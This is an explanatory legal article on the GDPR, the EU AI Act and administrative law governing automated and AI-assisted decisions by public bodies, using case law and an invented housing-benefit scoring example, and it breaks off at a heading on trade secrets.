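# Human oversight and the right to an explanation of AI-assisted administrative decisions under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

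## What happens when a public body decides with the help of AI?

Public bodies in the European Union use computer algorithms to help grant benefits, assess taxes, sort job seekers and choose whom to check for fraud. The people affected have some right to human involvement and some right to an explanation. These rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data; the AI Act, which governs artificial intelligence systems; and administrative law, most of it national, which governs how authorities treat people whatever tools they use. These laws impose overlapping but different duties, and a decision can fall under all of them or under administrative law alone.

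An administrative decision settles what a public authority will grant, allow or demand in a particular person's case. Building permits, public housing, tax assessments and passports all depend on such decisions. The Council of Europe's *Resolution (77) 31* (1977), a recommendation from a human rights organisation separate from the EU, defines them as individual measures in the exercise of public authority that directly affect someone's rights, liberties or interests. The people affected do not negotiate these decisions and, unlike a tenant choosing between landlords, cannot turn to a competitor. If a municipality refuses a tenant housing benefit, the tenant has no other municipality to ask, and the refusal stands until someone with the power to change it does so.

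Administrative law makes up for some of this imbalance with a hearing, reasons and an appeal. At the hearing, which may be in writing, the person can put forward facts before an adverse decision is made. The authority may, for example, be using an old address or last year's income. Reasons set out the facts and legal grounds of the decision, so that the person can see whether there is anything to contest and a court can test them. An appeal puts the case before someone with the power to correct the result. These protections depend on one another. Without reasons, a person who appeals has to guess what to contest, and a hearing is of little use to someone who does not know what the authority holds against them. National codes of procedure differ in much else, but *Administrative Procedure Acts in Europe* (della Cananea and Parona, 2024) finds that the right to be heard and the duty to give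 reasons seem to prevail everywhere.

These duties still apply when an authority uses a computer. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative-law principles, recommends treating an algorithm's decision as if an official had taken it, since nobody can hold a machine to account. The recommendations behind the handbook are not legally binding, however. In practice, an algorithm also works only with the kinds of data its designers provided for. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, imagine a system that rejects disability-benefit applications on rigid thresholds and leaves applicants no way to add medical or social context. Applicants may have a right to be heard, but what they say cannot affect the decision. For such cases, the Council of Europe wants authorities to provide another way to submit facts that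 the software cannot process.

### Four uses of algorithms

How serious these problems become depends on the job the algorithm does in the procedure.

No official examines the case before a fully automated decision goes out. Hungary fines speeding drivers in this way. According to Láncos's *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe* (2026), the notice must mention the automation and tell drivers that they may ask the authority for a review in a full procedure. Austria's parliament has approved a general power to automate decisions. The lower chamber passed it in September 2026, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), a parliamentary press release that gives fee notices and general subsidies as examples. Anyone who objects within two weeks gets a new decision from a human. Opposition members complained that the authorities,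 not parliament, would choose which matters to automate. The upper chamber approved the power on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

When an AI system only recommends a decision, an official still makes it, at least formally. For example, a program might compare a subsidy application with the conditions of the scheme and propose a refusal, which an official then signs. The official's work on the case distinguishes this kind of decision support from full automation. According to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the government's bill, a machine-made draft counts as a human decision if an official comprehensively checks its content and then confirms it. Spot checks are not enough, and neither is entering the data that starts the program. On this test, an official who signs whatever appears on the screen seems to be issuing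 automated decisions.

Authorities also use algorithms earlier in the procedure, to choose whom to investigate. A risk score is a number that an algorithm assigns to a person or file to predict an outcome such as fraud. Such scores appeal to agencies that cannot examine every file. The Netherlands used a profiling tool called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to detect social fraud until the District Court of The Hague struck it down in 2020. Selection can harm a person even if the investigator finds the file in order and closes it, because the person still has to live through the investigation, perhaps without learning what prompted it. An investigator who sees a high score first may also read an innocent mistake as a lie. Kastanas and Pavlidis recount that authorities in the Dutch childcare benefits affair used risk scores that falsely marked thousands of families as fraudsters.

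Officials can now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise a file or draft the letter that announces a decision. Older law hardly anticipated this use. These models generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and the reasons in a letter may come from the software even when the official reached the outcome unaided. *No Human Required*, an article by the digital rights campaign group epicenter.works, describes a British case from July 2026. The Home Office had refused asylum to a woman who had fled forced child marriage, citing a country policy document that appears never to have existed. The judge suspected that an AI system had invented the reference but made no finding on this. In the EU, supervisors are still finding out how widespread the practice is. The Danish Ombudsman, who oversees the administration on behalf of parliament,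 has started asking selected municipalities about their AI tools, including commercial language models, according to *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities’ use of AI for case processing* (2026).

### Written rules and learned models

In a rule-based program, people write the rules. A programmer might turn the statute on housing benefit into these instructions: if household income exceeds the limit, refuse; otherwise, subtract a fixed share of income from the rent and pay the rest. Anyone who can read the program can trace a refusal to a line of code, and that line to an article of the statute. Rule-based programs work best for procedures that handle many cases and in which the law leaves little to interpret.

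Developers of a learned model, also called a machine-learning model, start from data instead. They collect old files whose outcome they know, for instance files in which investigators did or did not find incorrect information. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. One of the simplest models, logistic regression, adds up weighted facts and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 100:

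score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact from the file, and each w is a weight learned in training. Suppose, with made-up weights, that z starts at −2, rises by 0.5 for each change of address in the past two years, and rises by 1.5 if the stated income differs from the tax record. An applicant with two changes of address and an income mismatch has a z of 0.5 and a score of 62. Without the mismatch, z is −1 and the score is 27.

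The model gives weight to how often people have moved house because, in the old files, those who had moved more often also had more errors. No official decided that moving is suspicious, and the statute need not mention it. The Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes warn that factors outside the statutory conditions, some of them irrelevant or even discriminatory, can determine a result without anyone noticing. The old files also depend on where investigators looked. If they used to concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, they will have found most of their errors there, and a model that learns from their findings will give high scores to people who live in those places.

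A learned model can still be easy to follow. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, gives the example of a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, so a loan officer can trace each step from income and credit history to the result. For more complex models, such as language models, analysts have to rely on methods that only approximate the path from input to output.

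These differences affect whether an authority can call the result its own. In the Austrian scheme, the head of an authority can approve a rule-based program in advance because its programming determines every outcome. For learned models, the notes call for traceable training data and a documented test phase. The group epicenter.works considers these standard IT measures and objects that lawmakers have extended a framework for predictable software to language models. This objection is much stronger for language models than for a small decision tree, because an official can inspect every branch of the tree before approving it.

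### The GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, has applied since May 2018. It binds companies and public bodies when they process personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, and it protects people's fundamental rights, above all the right to the protection of those data. It applies whether the software uses written rules or a learned model. Most duties fall on the controller, whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing. A benefits agency that decides to score its applicants is a controller even if a software company runs the servers as a processor, handling the data on the agency's behalf. When police forces process data to prevent or prosecute crime, a separate directive applies instead of the GDPR.

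The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems and the organisations that make and use them. It aims to improve the internal market, promote trustworthy AI and protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current definitions. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 of the preamble excludes software that merely executes rules written by people, so a simple program for issuing fines may fall outside the AI Act but still fall under the GDPR. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority. Public bodies are mostly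 deployers, but a ministry that commissions a system and runs it under its own name is also the provider. The strictest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which include many public-sector uses. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and has delayed key obligations, as White & Case report in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so a public body may have to comply with both in a single case.

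### An invented case

In this fictional example, a municipality that pays housing benefit has bought a machine-learning model from a software company, which sells the model under the company's name. The model scores each application from 0 to 100 for the risk that it contains incorrect information. If the score is above 70, the municipality suspends payment and opens an investigation. An official signs each suspension. One applicant, who wants to renew a benefit covering part of the rent, scores 75.

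Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the municipality is the deployer. The municipality is also the controller under the GDPR. The municipality answers to the applicant for the suspension, but the company designed the model and may be the only one that knows its details. Kastanas and Pavlidis consider this arrangement a common reason people struggle to find out who is accountable.

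A score of 75 means that three in four such applications contain incorrect information only if the developers have calibrated the scores against real outcomes. Without calibration, it only ranks this application above one with a score of 60. Incorrect information is not necessarily fraud, since people misread forms. Although the model is learned, the threshold is a written rule. Somebody in the municipality set it at 70, and at 80 this applicant's payments would have continued.

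The score selects the applicant for an investigation, much as a SyRI score might have done, but the payments also stop immediately, before anyone has established that anything in the application is wrong. Formally, the official has made this decision. The official exercises judgement if they open the file, compare the stated income with the tax record, and have the authority and time to let the payments continue. But if they have forty suspensions to sign in a morning and see only the scores, the municipality in effect made the decision when it set the threshold.

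In its letter to the applicant, the municipality could say only that it has suspended payment pending an investigation. It could add that it used an algorithm, that the score was 75, or which entries in the application raised the score. The applicant would need to know those entries to find a wrong one and correct it before the next rent is due. No single law settles both who must really decide on the suspension and what the municipality must tell the applicant.

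## When does the GDPR forbid an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether the municipality may leave the suspension of housing benefit to its model. It gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their reliability or economic situation. It often produces a risk score. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, no human had a meaningful part in it, and its effects are serious enough. If any of these conditions is not met, the municipality must still comply with the rest of the GDPR.

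In principle, Article 22 forbids the decisions it covers, whether or not the person objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted this reading in December 2023, in the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), which concerned credit scores. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the word "right" meant that Article 22 had no effect until somebody invoked it. If it did, the municipality could automate every suspension and wait for objections. Under a prohibition, it needs a justification before it sends the first letter. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes the prohibition reading as the dominant one among scholars and data protection authorities, and argues that a duty to object would weigh most on the people least equipped to handle it. That argument is strong for benefits, because the tenant in the example knows only that the money has stopped, and can hardly object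 to an automated decision without knowing that there was one.

### Decisions and their effects

Article 22 covers more than formal administrative decisions. Under Recital 71, a decision may include a "measure", and the recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly, to cover acts that can affect a person in many ways. If the municipality's software blocked a payment without producing a letter, the block could therefore be a decision. A fee notice from a simple rule-based program that falls outside the AI Act could also be one.

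A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The guidelines on Article 22 by the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the national data protection authorities until 2018, are still the usual starting point. Their examples include the denial of child or housing benefit, refusal of entry to a country and denial of citizenship. Most final decisions of public bodies meet this condition. The suspension in the invented case does too, because the tenant loses, at least for a time, a payment the law provides for.

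The alternative condition, a similarly significant effect, matters for everything an authority does before or alongside the formal decision. According to the guidelines, an effect qualifies if it seriously affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it is prolonged or permanent, or, at the extreme, if it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Their examples are access to credit, health services, jobs and education. The guidelines set no amount in euros, and a uniform amount would make little sense, because someone who goes without €200 for a month may only miss a holiday, while someone else may lose their home.

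The effect does not have to be harmful. Suppose the municipality let its model approve every renewal application with a score below 20, without any official looking at it. These decisions would benefit the tenants, but each renewal would establish a legal entitlement and so come within the wording of Article 22. An obvious use of automation is to approve the easy cases and leave the difficult ones to staff. An agency that does so needs a legal ground for the approvals as well.

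### Why public bodies need a law

Article 22(2) contains three exceptions. A controller may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it.

Public bodies can seldom rely on the exceptions for contracts and consent in Article 22(2). A tenant who applies for housing benefit does not enter into a contract with the municipality. Consent must be freely given, which recital 43 of the GDPR considers unlikely where the parties are clearly unequal, in particular where the controller is a public authority. A tenant who needs the benefit to pay next month's rent cannot easily refuse. Public bodies therefore usually need authorisation by law under Article 22(2)(b).

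A statute that only requires the municipality to pay housing benefit to eligible tenants is unlikely to be enough to authorise an automated decision, because it does not specify whether the municipality may decide without an official. Recital 71 refers to decisions that the law has "expressly authorised", and mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose. The authorising law must also apply to the controller and lay down suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

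The GDPR gives little detail about these measures. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. It does not mention decisions authorised by law, but in the Court's view in the SCHUFA judgment, an authorising law must provide for the same three rights, which largely prevents legislatures from offering less. The law must also require appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, and measures that minimise errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. National law cannot exempt a controller from the GDPR's general principles or from the need for a lawful basis for processing the data. The German court that had referred the case doubted whether Germany's provision on credit scoring met these conditions, and the Court of Justice left that court to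 decide.

Under these safeguards, human intervention comes after the decision, when the person asks for it, and does not make the original decision a human one. Under Austria's new power to automate, an objection leads to a fresh decision by an official, but the first decision remains solely automated and is lawful only because a statute allows it. National legislatures have used Article 22(2)(b) in different ways. Dutch law, for instance, has a general exception for automated decisions in the public interest, but it excludes decisions based on profiling.

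The GDPR sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may be based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. An authority therefore needs a more carefully drafted law to automate decisions on disability benefits than to automate decisions on parking permits.

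Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, sets a parallel rule for the police and other criminal justice authorities. Member states must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an *adverse* legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision. Contract and consent are not exceptions. The authorising law must give the person at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 also bans profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of special categories of data, which Article 22 does not. A police force that used a model to predict which suspects will become violent would be subject to Article 11, but its decisions on its own staff's holiday requests would fall under the GDPR.

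### When the score is the decision

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having a computer produce a score and someone else decide what to do about it. The SCHUFA judgment dealt with such an arrangement.

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete some of it. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

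The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard her case, had found that a consumer with too low a score would be refused a loan in almost all cases. On that basis the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank decided, the woman could not demand information about the logic of the decision from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have taken one. The bank would have taken one but might not know how the score came about. (What information she could demand is a matter for the GDPR's rules on access.)

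The Court did not define how strongly a decision must draw on a score to meet its test. A bank that follows a low score in almost every case clearly meets it, but the judgment sets no percentage for less extreme cases. Agreement between scores and decisions is also ambiguous evidence of reliance. If officials suspend payment for 95 of 100 applicants with high scores, they may be copying the model, or the model may be flagging files that any careful official would have stopped. To tell which, we need to know what else the officials looked at and whether they would have reached the same result without the score.

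If a ministry runs the housing-benefit model and sends its scores to municipalities, which suspend payments based on them, the arrangement closely resembles the one between SCHUFA and the banks. The Court's reasoning rests on the broad meaning of "decision" and on the gap in protection, and a tenant dealing with two authorities faces the same gap as a borrower dealing with a bank and a credit agency. The ministry would therefore probably need a law that authorises the scoring itself, although the judgment concerned contracts and the ministry could argue that benefits are not contractual.

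In the invented case, one municipality does both the scoring and the suspension, so no third party is involved and the tenant can ask a single controller for information. One could therefore read the SCHUFA judgment as irrelevant here and look only at what the official does before signing. Mike reads the case law more broadly, so that an intermediate output can be an automated decision wherever it materially shapes the later outcome. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has also applied the judgment to a single agency, in the job-seeker case below. For the municipality, the two readings will usually give the same result. If officials suspend payments because the score is above 70, the decision is automated whether one treats the score or the official's sign-off as the decision.

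Mike goes further and proposes assessing successive automated steps together when their combined effect on a person's livelihood, credit, services or public benefits is significant. For example, an agency might automatically flag a tenant, then move the application to a slower queue, then demand more documents, with no single step serious enough to trigger Article 22. The proposal would prevent agencies from avoiding Article 22 by splitting a decision into minor steps. However, it goes beyond the SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a single score with an almost certain consequence, and an agency could have trouble predicting which step would make the combined effect significant.

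### Selection for an investigation

It is less clear whether selecting someone for an investigation triggers Article 22. An agency can argue that a check takes nothing away from an honest recipient, that all benefit recipients have to accept checks, and that an investigator will decide about the benefit later. If selection counted, the tax office might also need a special law for a routine task like sorting returns by size.

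However, an investigation burdens people even if nothing comes of it. In its 2020 judgment on SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection tool, the District Court of The Hague held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even though the report was not a finding of fraud. The court based its ruling on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and did not decide whether Article 22 also forbade the reports. Recital 71 also suggests that monitoring for fraud and tax evasion can involve an automated decision, since it lists such monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions.

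For the cases in between, Mike distinguishes between passing someone over in a single transaction and changing their standing within a system. On this view, merely being passed over once is not a significant effect, but being flagged, downgraded or sanctioned is, because it determines what the person can get from the system in future. Mike develops this idea from case law across several sectors, and it carries over quite well to public bodies. A request for one missing payslip does not change the recipient's standing, whereas a fraud flag does if it stays on file, triggers further checks and makes officials distrust later applications. An agency would therefore have to examine how its staff and systems use a flag before it could know whether Article 22 applies to creating one.

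The municipality in the invented case cannot benefit from the uncertainty, because it combines selection with an immediate suspension of payment, and the suspension itself has a legal effect.

### How much the official must do

A public body without an authorising law can still use a model if a human takes a real part in each decision. According to the Working Party's guidelines, a controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also recommend that controllers record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires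 for risky processing.

With forty suspensions to sign in a morning and only the scores to go by, the official in the invented case would fail this test. A junior employee who sees that a score is wrong but needs a supervisor's permission to depart from it would also fail. Mike adds a less obvious requirement, that reviewers should have criteria for interpreting the output. An official who does not know what a score of 75 means, or which facts would justify disregarding it, may be free to reject the score but still have no basis for doing so.

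The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, set out these conditions in more detail in its 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention. It groups the questions that an organisation should ask under people, technology and design, process, and governance. This shifts attention from the individual reviewer to circumstances that the reviewer has usually not chosen. Time pressure, poor training or a screen that presents the algorithm's result as the obvious answer can each make a review meaningless. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the controller must demonstrate that its decisions comply. A municipality that relies on its officials' judgement would do well to record what they consulted and how often they departed from the score, rather than just keep a list of signatures.

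The Court of Justice has considered what human review should involve in a related field, the screening of air passengers. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, it noted that individual review had found at least five out of six people matched by the automated systems in 2018 and 2019 to have been matched wrongly. EU law already required staff to check each match. The Court added that member states had to lay down clear and precise rules for this check, with objective criteria, so that reviewers would decide uniformly and without discrimination. If the reviewer's finding differs from the computer's, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's. These requirements show what the Court regards as a serious check, although they come from the directive on passenger data and do not bind a benefits agency directly.

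Neither the guidelines nor the case law requires the official to be right or to change a particular share of the outcomes. Whether reviewers who meet all these conditions notice a model's mistakes is an empirical question, and there are experiments on it.

### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a statistical model to sort job seekers into three groups by their prospects. The model used characteristics such as age, gender, education, health impairments and previous employment. Job seekers with at least a 66 per cent chance of finding three months' work within seven months would go into the high group. Those with less than a 25 per cent chance of finding six months' work within two years would go into the low group, and everyone else into the middle group. The grouping would affect the kind of support the service offered, and expensive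 training would go mainly to the middle group. Counsellors were supposed to check the classification and could change it.

The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, effective January 2021, because it found no sufficient legal basis for this profiling. The employment service appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which overturned the ban in December 2020. The court held that the statute governing the service provided a legal basis, and that Article 22 did not prohibit the system because the counsellor made the final decision.

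The data protection authority appealed, and on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set the lower court's ruling aside. It accepted that helping people into work is a task in the public interest for which the service may process data. But it held that the calculation itself could be an automated decision prohibited by Article 22, even though counsellors made the final decision, if the calculated prospects played a decisive part in how they assigned people to a group. The service would then need a law that met the conditions of Article 22(2)(b). The court sent the case back because the lower court had not made sufficient findings on how much the calculation influenced counsellors in practice.

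Under the ruling, the legal answer depends on how counsellors in job centres do their daily work. An agency that has not yet introduced its system has no record of how they will use it. Instructions and training can show what the agency intends, but a pilot that records what counsellors did with the model's suggestions would be better evidence. However, counsellors who know they are in a pilot may be more attentive than they will be two years later.

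### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty under Article 22 discussed here was imposed on a private company. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated accounts whose reviews stayed low. Drivers could not earn income through Uber while they were locked out. The investigation began after a French human rights league submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the authority in Paris. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The case concerns events between 2018 and 2022.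 Uber has since stopped the violations, but it has appealed and there is no final judgment.

A temporary deactivation is close to what the municipality does in the invented case. Both stop a payment on which someone may depend because of a suspicion that nobody has yet investigated. In the Dutch authority's view, Article 22 applied to the deactivation even though it was temporary. A public body could not rely on the defences open to a company, such as necessity for a contract, and would have to show that a statute authorises the decision or that its officials were meaningfully involved in it.

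In an earlier Dutch case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a claim in April 2023 by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialised team had reviewed the cases. The court was not satisfied that the team's role had been much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear its members' qualifications or shown that anyone had spoken to the drivers first. An authority that stops a benefit without hearing the recipient is open to the same criticism, and may also breach the right to be heard.

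### The proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The proposed version would instead state when a controller may take such decisions, and would keep contract, consent and authorisation by law as the only grounds.

The proposal would make the contract ground easier to use. According to the Working Party's guidelines, automation is currently not necessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists, and letting an employee decide may be one. The law firm Philip Lee summarises the proposal as permitting solely automated decisions for the performance of a contract even if a human alternative exists. This would change little for a benefits agency, because it has no contract with its applicants. It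 could matter to a municipal housing company that lets flats on ordinary leases and wants to screen prospective tenants automatically.

EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal turns away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *Assessment of the first draft*, on the governments' initial response, it also warns that controllers could justify automated decisions more easily in contractual settings. The second objection is more concrete, because allowing a controller to automate "only" in three situations forbids the same decisions as a prohibition with three exceptions. The wording could still affect how courts treat doubtful cases, since they tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and the SCHUFA judgment based its prohibition on a text worded as a right.

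The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council, had reservations too. Their first compromise draft removed the Commission's amendment and left Article 22 as it was, as EDRi reported with approval. The second included a milder amendment. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, reports that several governments had asked for a text that preserved the prohibition, its limited exemptions and its character as a right. Recital 38 of the draft nevertheless kept the Commission's position that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. In a later draft, the recital also affirmed people's right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*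 reports. By then the text had regained the structure of Article 22 that critics wanted, but not the stricter test for contracts.

The member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after examining a compromise without adopting it (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The disputes that made the news were about other parts of the package. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, focuses on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and does not mention Article 22.

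The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position. In June 2026, its committees for civil liberties and industry published a joint draft report that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rijo reports that members have since had more than 1,000 amendments to deal with, and Rudl expects Parliament's position in February. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after Parliament adopts its position. Until that text applies, public bodies must follow the current Article 22.

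## What explanation does the GDPR guarantee?

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR use the same words to require controllers to inform people about automated decisions, but they apply at different times. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, for example through the municipality's application form. Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere, such as the tax office. Under both articles, the controller must inform people without being asked. Article 15 gives people a right of access, which they can use at any time, including after a decision.

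Under Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h), the controller must disclose the existence of automated decision-making covered by Article 22. "At least in those cases", it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person. Article 12 requires plain language and an intelligible form, and normally gives the controller one month to answer a request. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards for automated decisions.

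These provisions could require either of two different statements. The municipality could state in a leaflet that its model considers income, household size and address history, and that it suspends payment if the score is above 70. Or it could tell the tenant that their score was high because the income they stated differs from the tax record.

### The dispute over the text

Before the GDPR applied, scholars disagreed about whether it guaranteed people an explanation of a specific decision about them. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that it guaranteed only an explanation of how a system works in general, which they called a "right to be informed".

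They pointed out that a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot itself create a duty. They also noted that Article 22(3) lists almost the same safeguards as recital 71 but leaves out the explanation. The drafting history suggested that the omission was deliberate. Parliament wanted a right to an explanation in the article itself, but the Council proposed putting it in the recital, and the final text followed the Council.

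Wachter and colleagues argued that Articles 13 and 14 could not fill the gap, because the controller has to give the information they require before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 repeats the wording of those articles, and its phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, so Wachter and colleagues expected it to require the same general information. They conceded that the wording alone did not settle the matter, since people can request access after a decision. But under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, most member states had required only general information about a system.

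Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that the debate had neglected the most relevant words, "meaningful information about the logic involved". They argued that a right to such information is a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. The information must be meaningful to the person concerned, who presumably has no technical training, and must enable that person to do something, such as contest the decision or work out whether they have a discrimination claim. On this reading, it does not matter that recital 71 is not binding, because the recital only supports a right that Articles 13 to 15 already contain.

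Selbst and Powles also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally produces the same output for the same input, so anyone with a complete explanation of the model and their own data could work out their own result. But neither side thought that the GDPR required a complete explanation. A municipality could list its model's inputs accurately without revealing which ones had raised a particular tenant's score. Selbst and Powles thought such a list would help people spot some errors but would not be much of an explanation. Their case therefore depends mainly on what the information is for. If people are supposed to use it to contest a decision, it has to tell them something about that decision.

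### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The Court of Justice addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this information was not enough.

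That ruling became final, but CK still received no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, considered the agency to have done its duty, although the agency had given CK no further information since the ruling. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The court had reason to want such a check, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

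The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court began with the wording, which differs between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. The Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". The Court concluded that the right covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller automatically uses personal data to reach a specific result. Article 12 also requires that people be able to understand this information.

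The Court reasoned that, when a decision is solely automated, the right of access mainly serves to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

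The judgment largely supports Selbst and Powles on decisions covered by Article 22. The Court held that the right of access extends to individual decisions, whereas Wachter and colleagues had concluded that it did not. They were right that recitals do not create rights, and the Court used recital 71 only to interpret Article 15. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided between a limited right to be informed and a full right to an explanation. Since the judgment, this division matters mostly for how much detail a controller owes and for decisions outside Article 22.

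### Formulas and changed data

According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how. Merely sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail does not meet this standard, because the Court considers neither concise and intelligible enough. The controller must explain even a complex model. A municipality that cannot explain which data its own model used and how would be in breach, even if the model is accurate.

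The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. In an example with invented figures, the municipality might write that the score would have been 40 instead of 75 if the stated income had matched the tax record, and that payments would then have continued. The tenant would know from this which documents to look for.

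Such a statement helps less if the score was high because the tenant had moved house several times, since that is true and there is nothing to correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Edwards and Veale's 2017 objection that even an accurate account is not a meaningful explanation if people cannot use it to contest, correct or object. The tenant could still argue that moving house should not count against anyone, but would need to know why the municipality thinks it should. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether a counterfactual explanation would be enough for CK, so controllers cannot assume that it always is.

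CK's two assessments contradicted each other, so the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the profile it produced for the phone operator and why that profile differed from the result it had given her. If the agency had withheld the profile, she could obtain it under the general right of access to personal data, which also allows people to check whether the data are correct.

### Trade secrets

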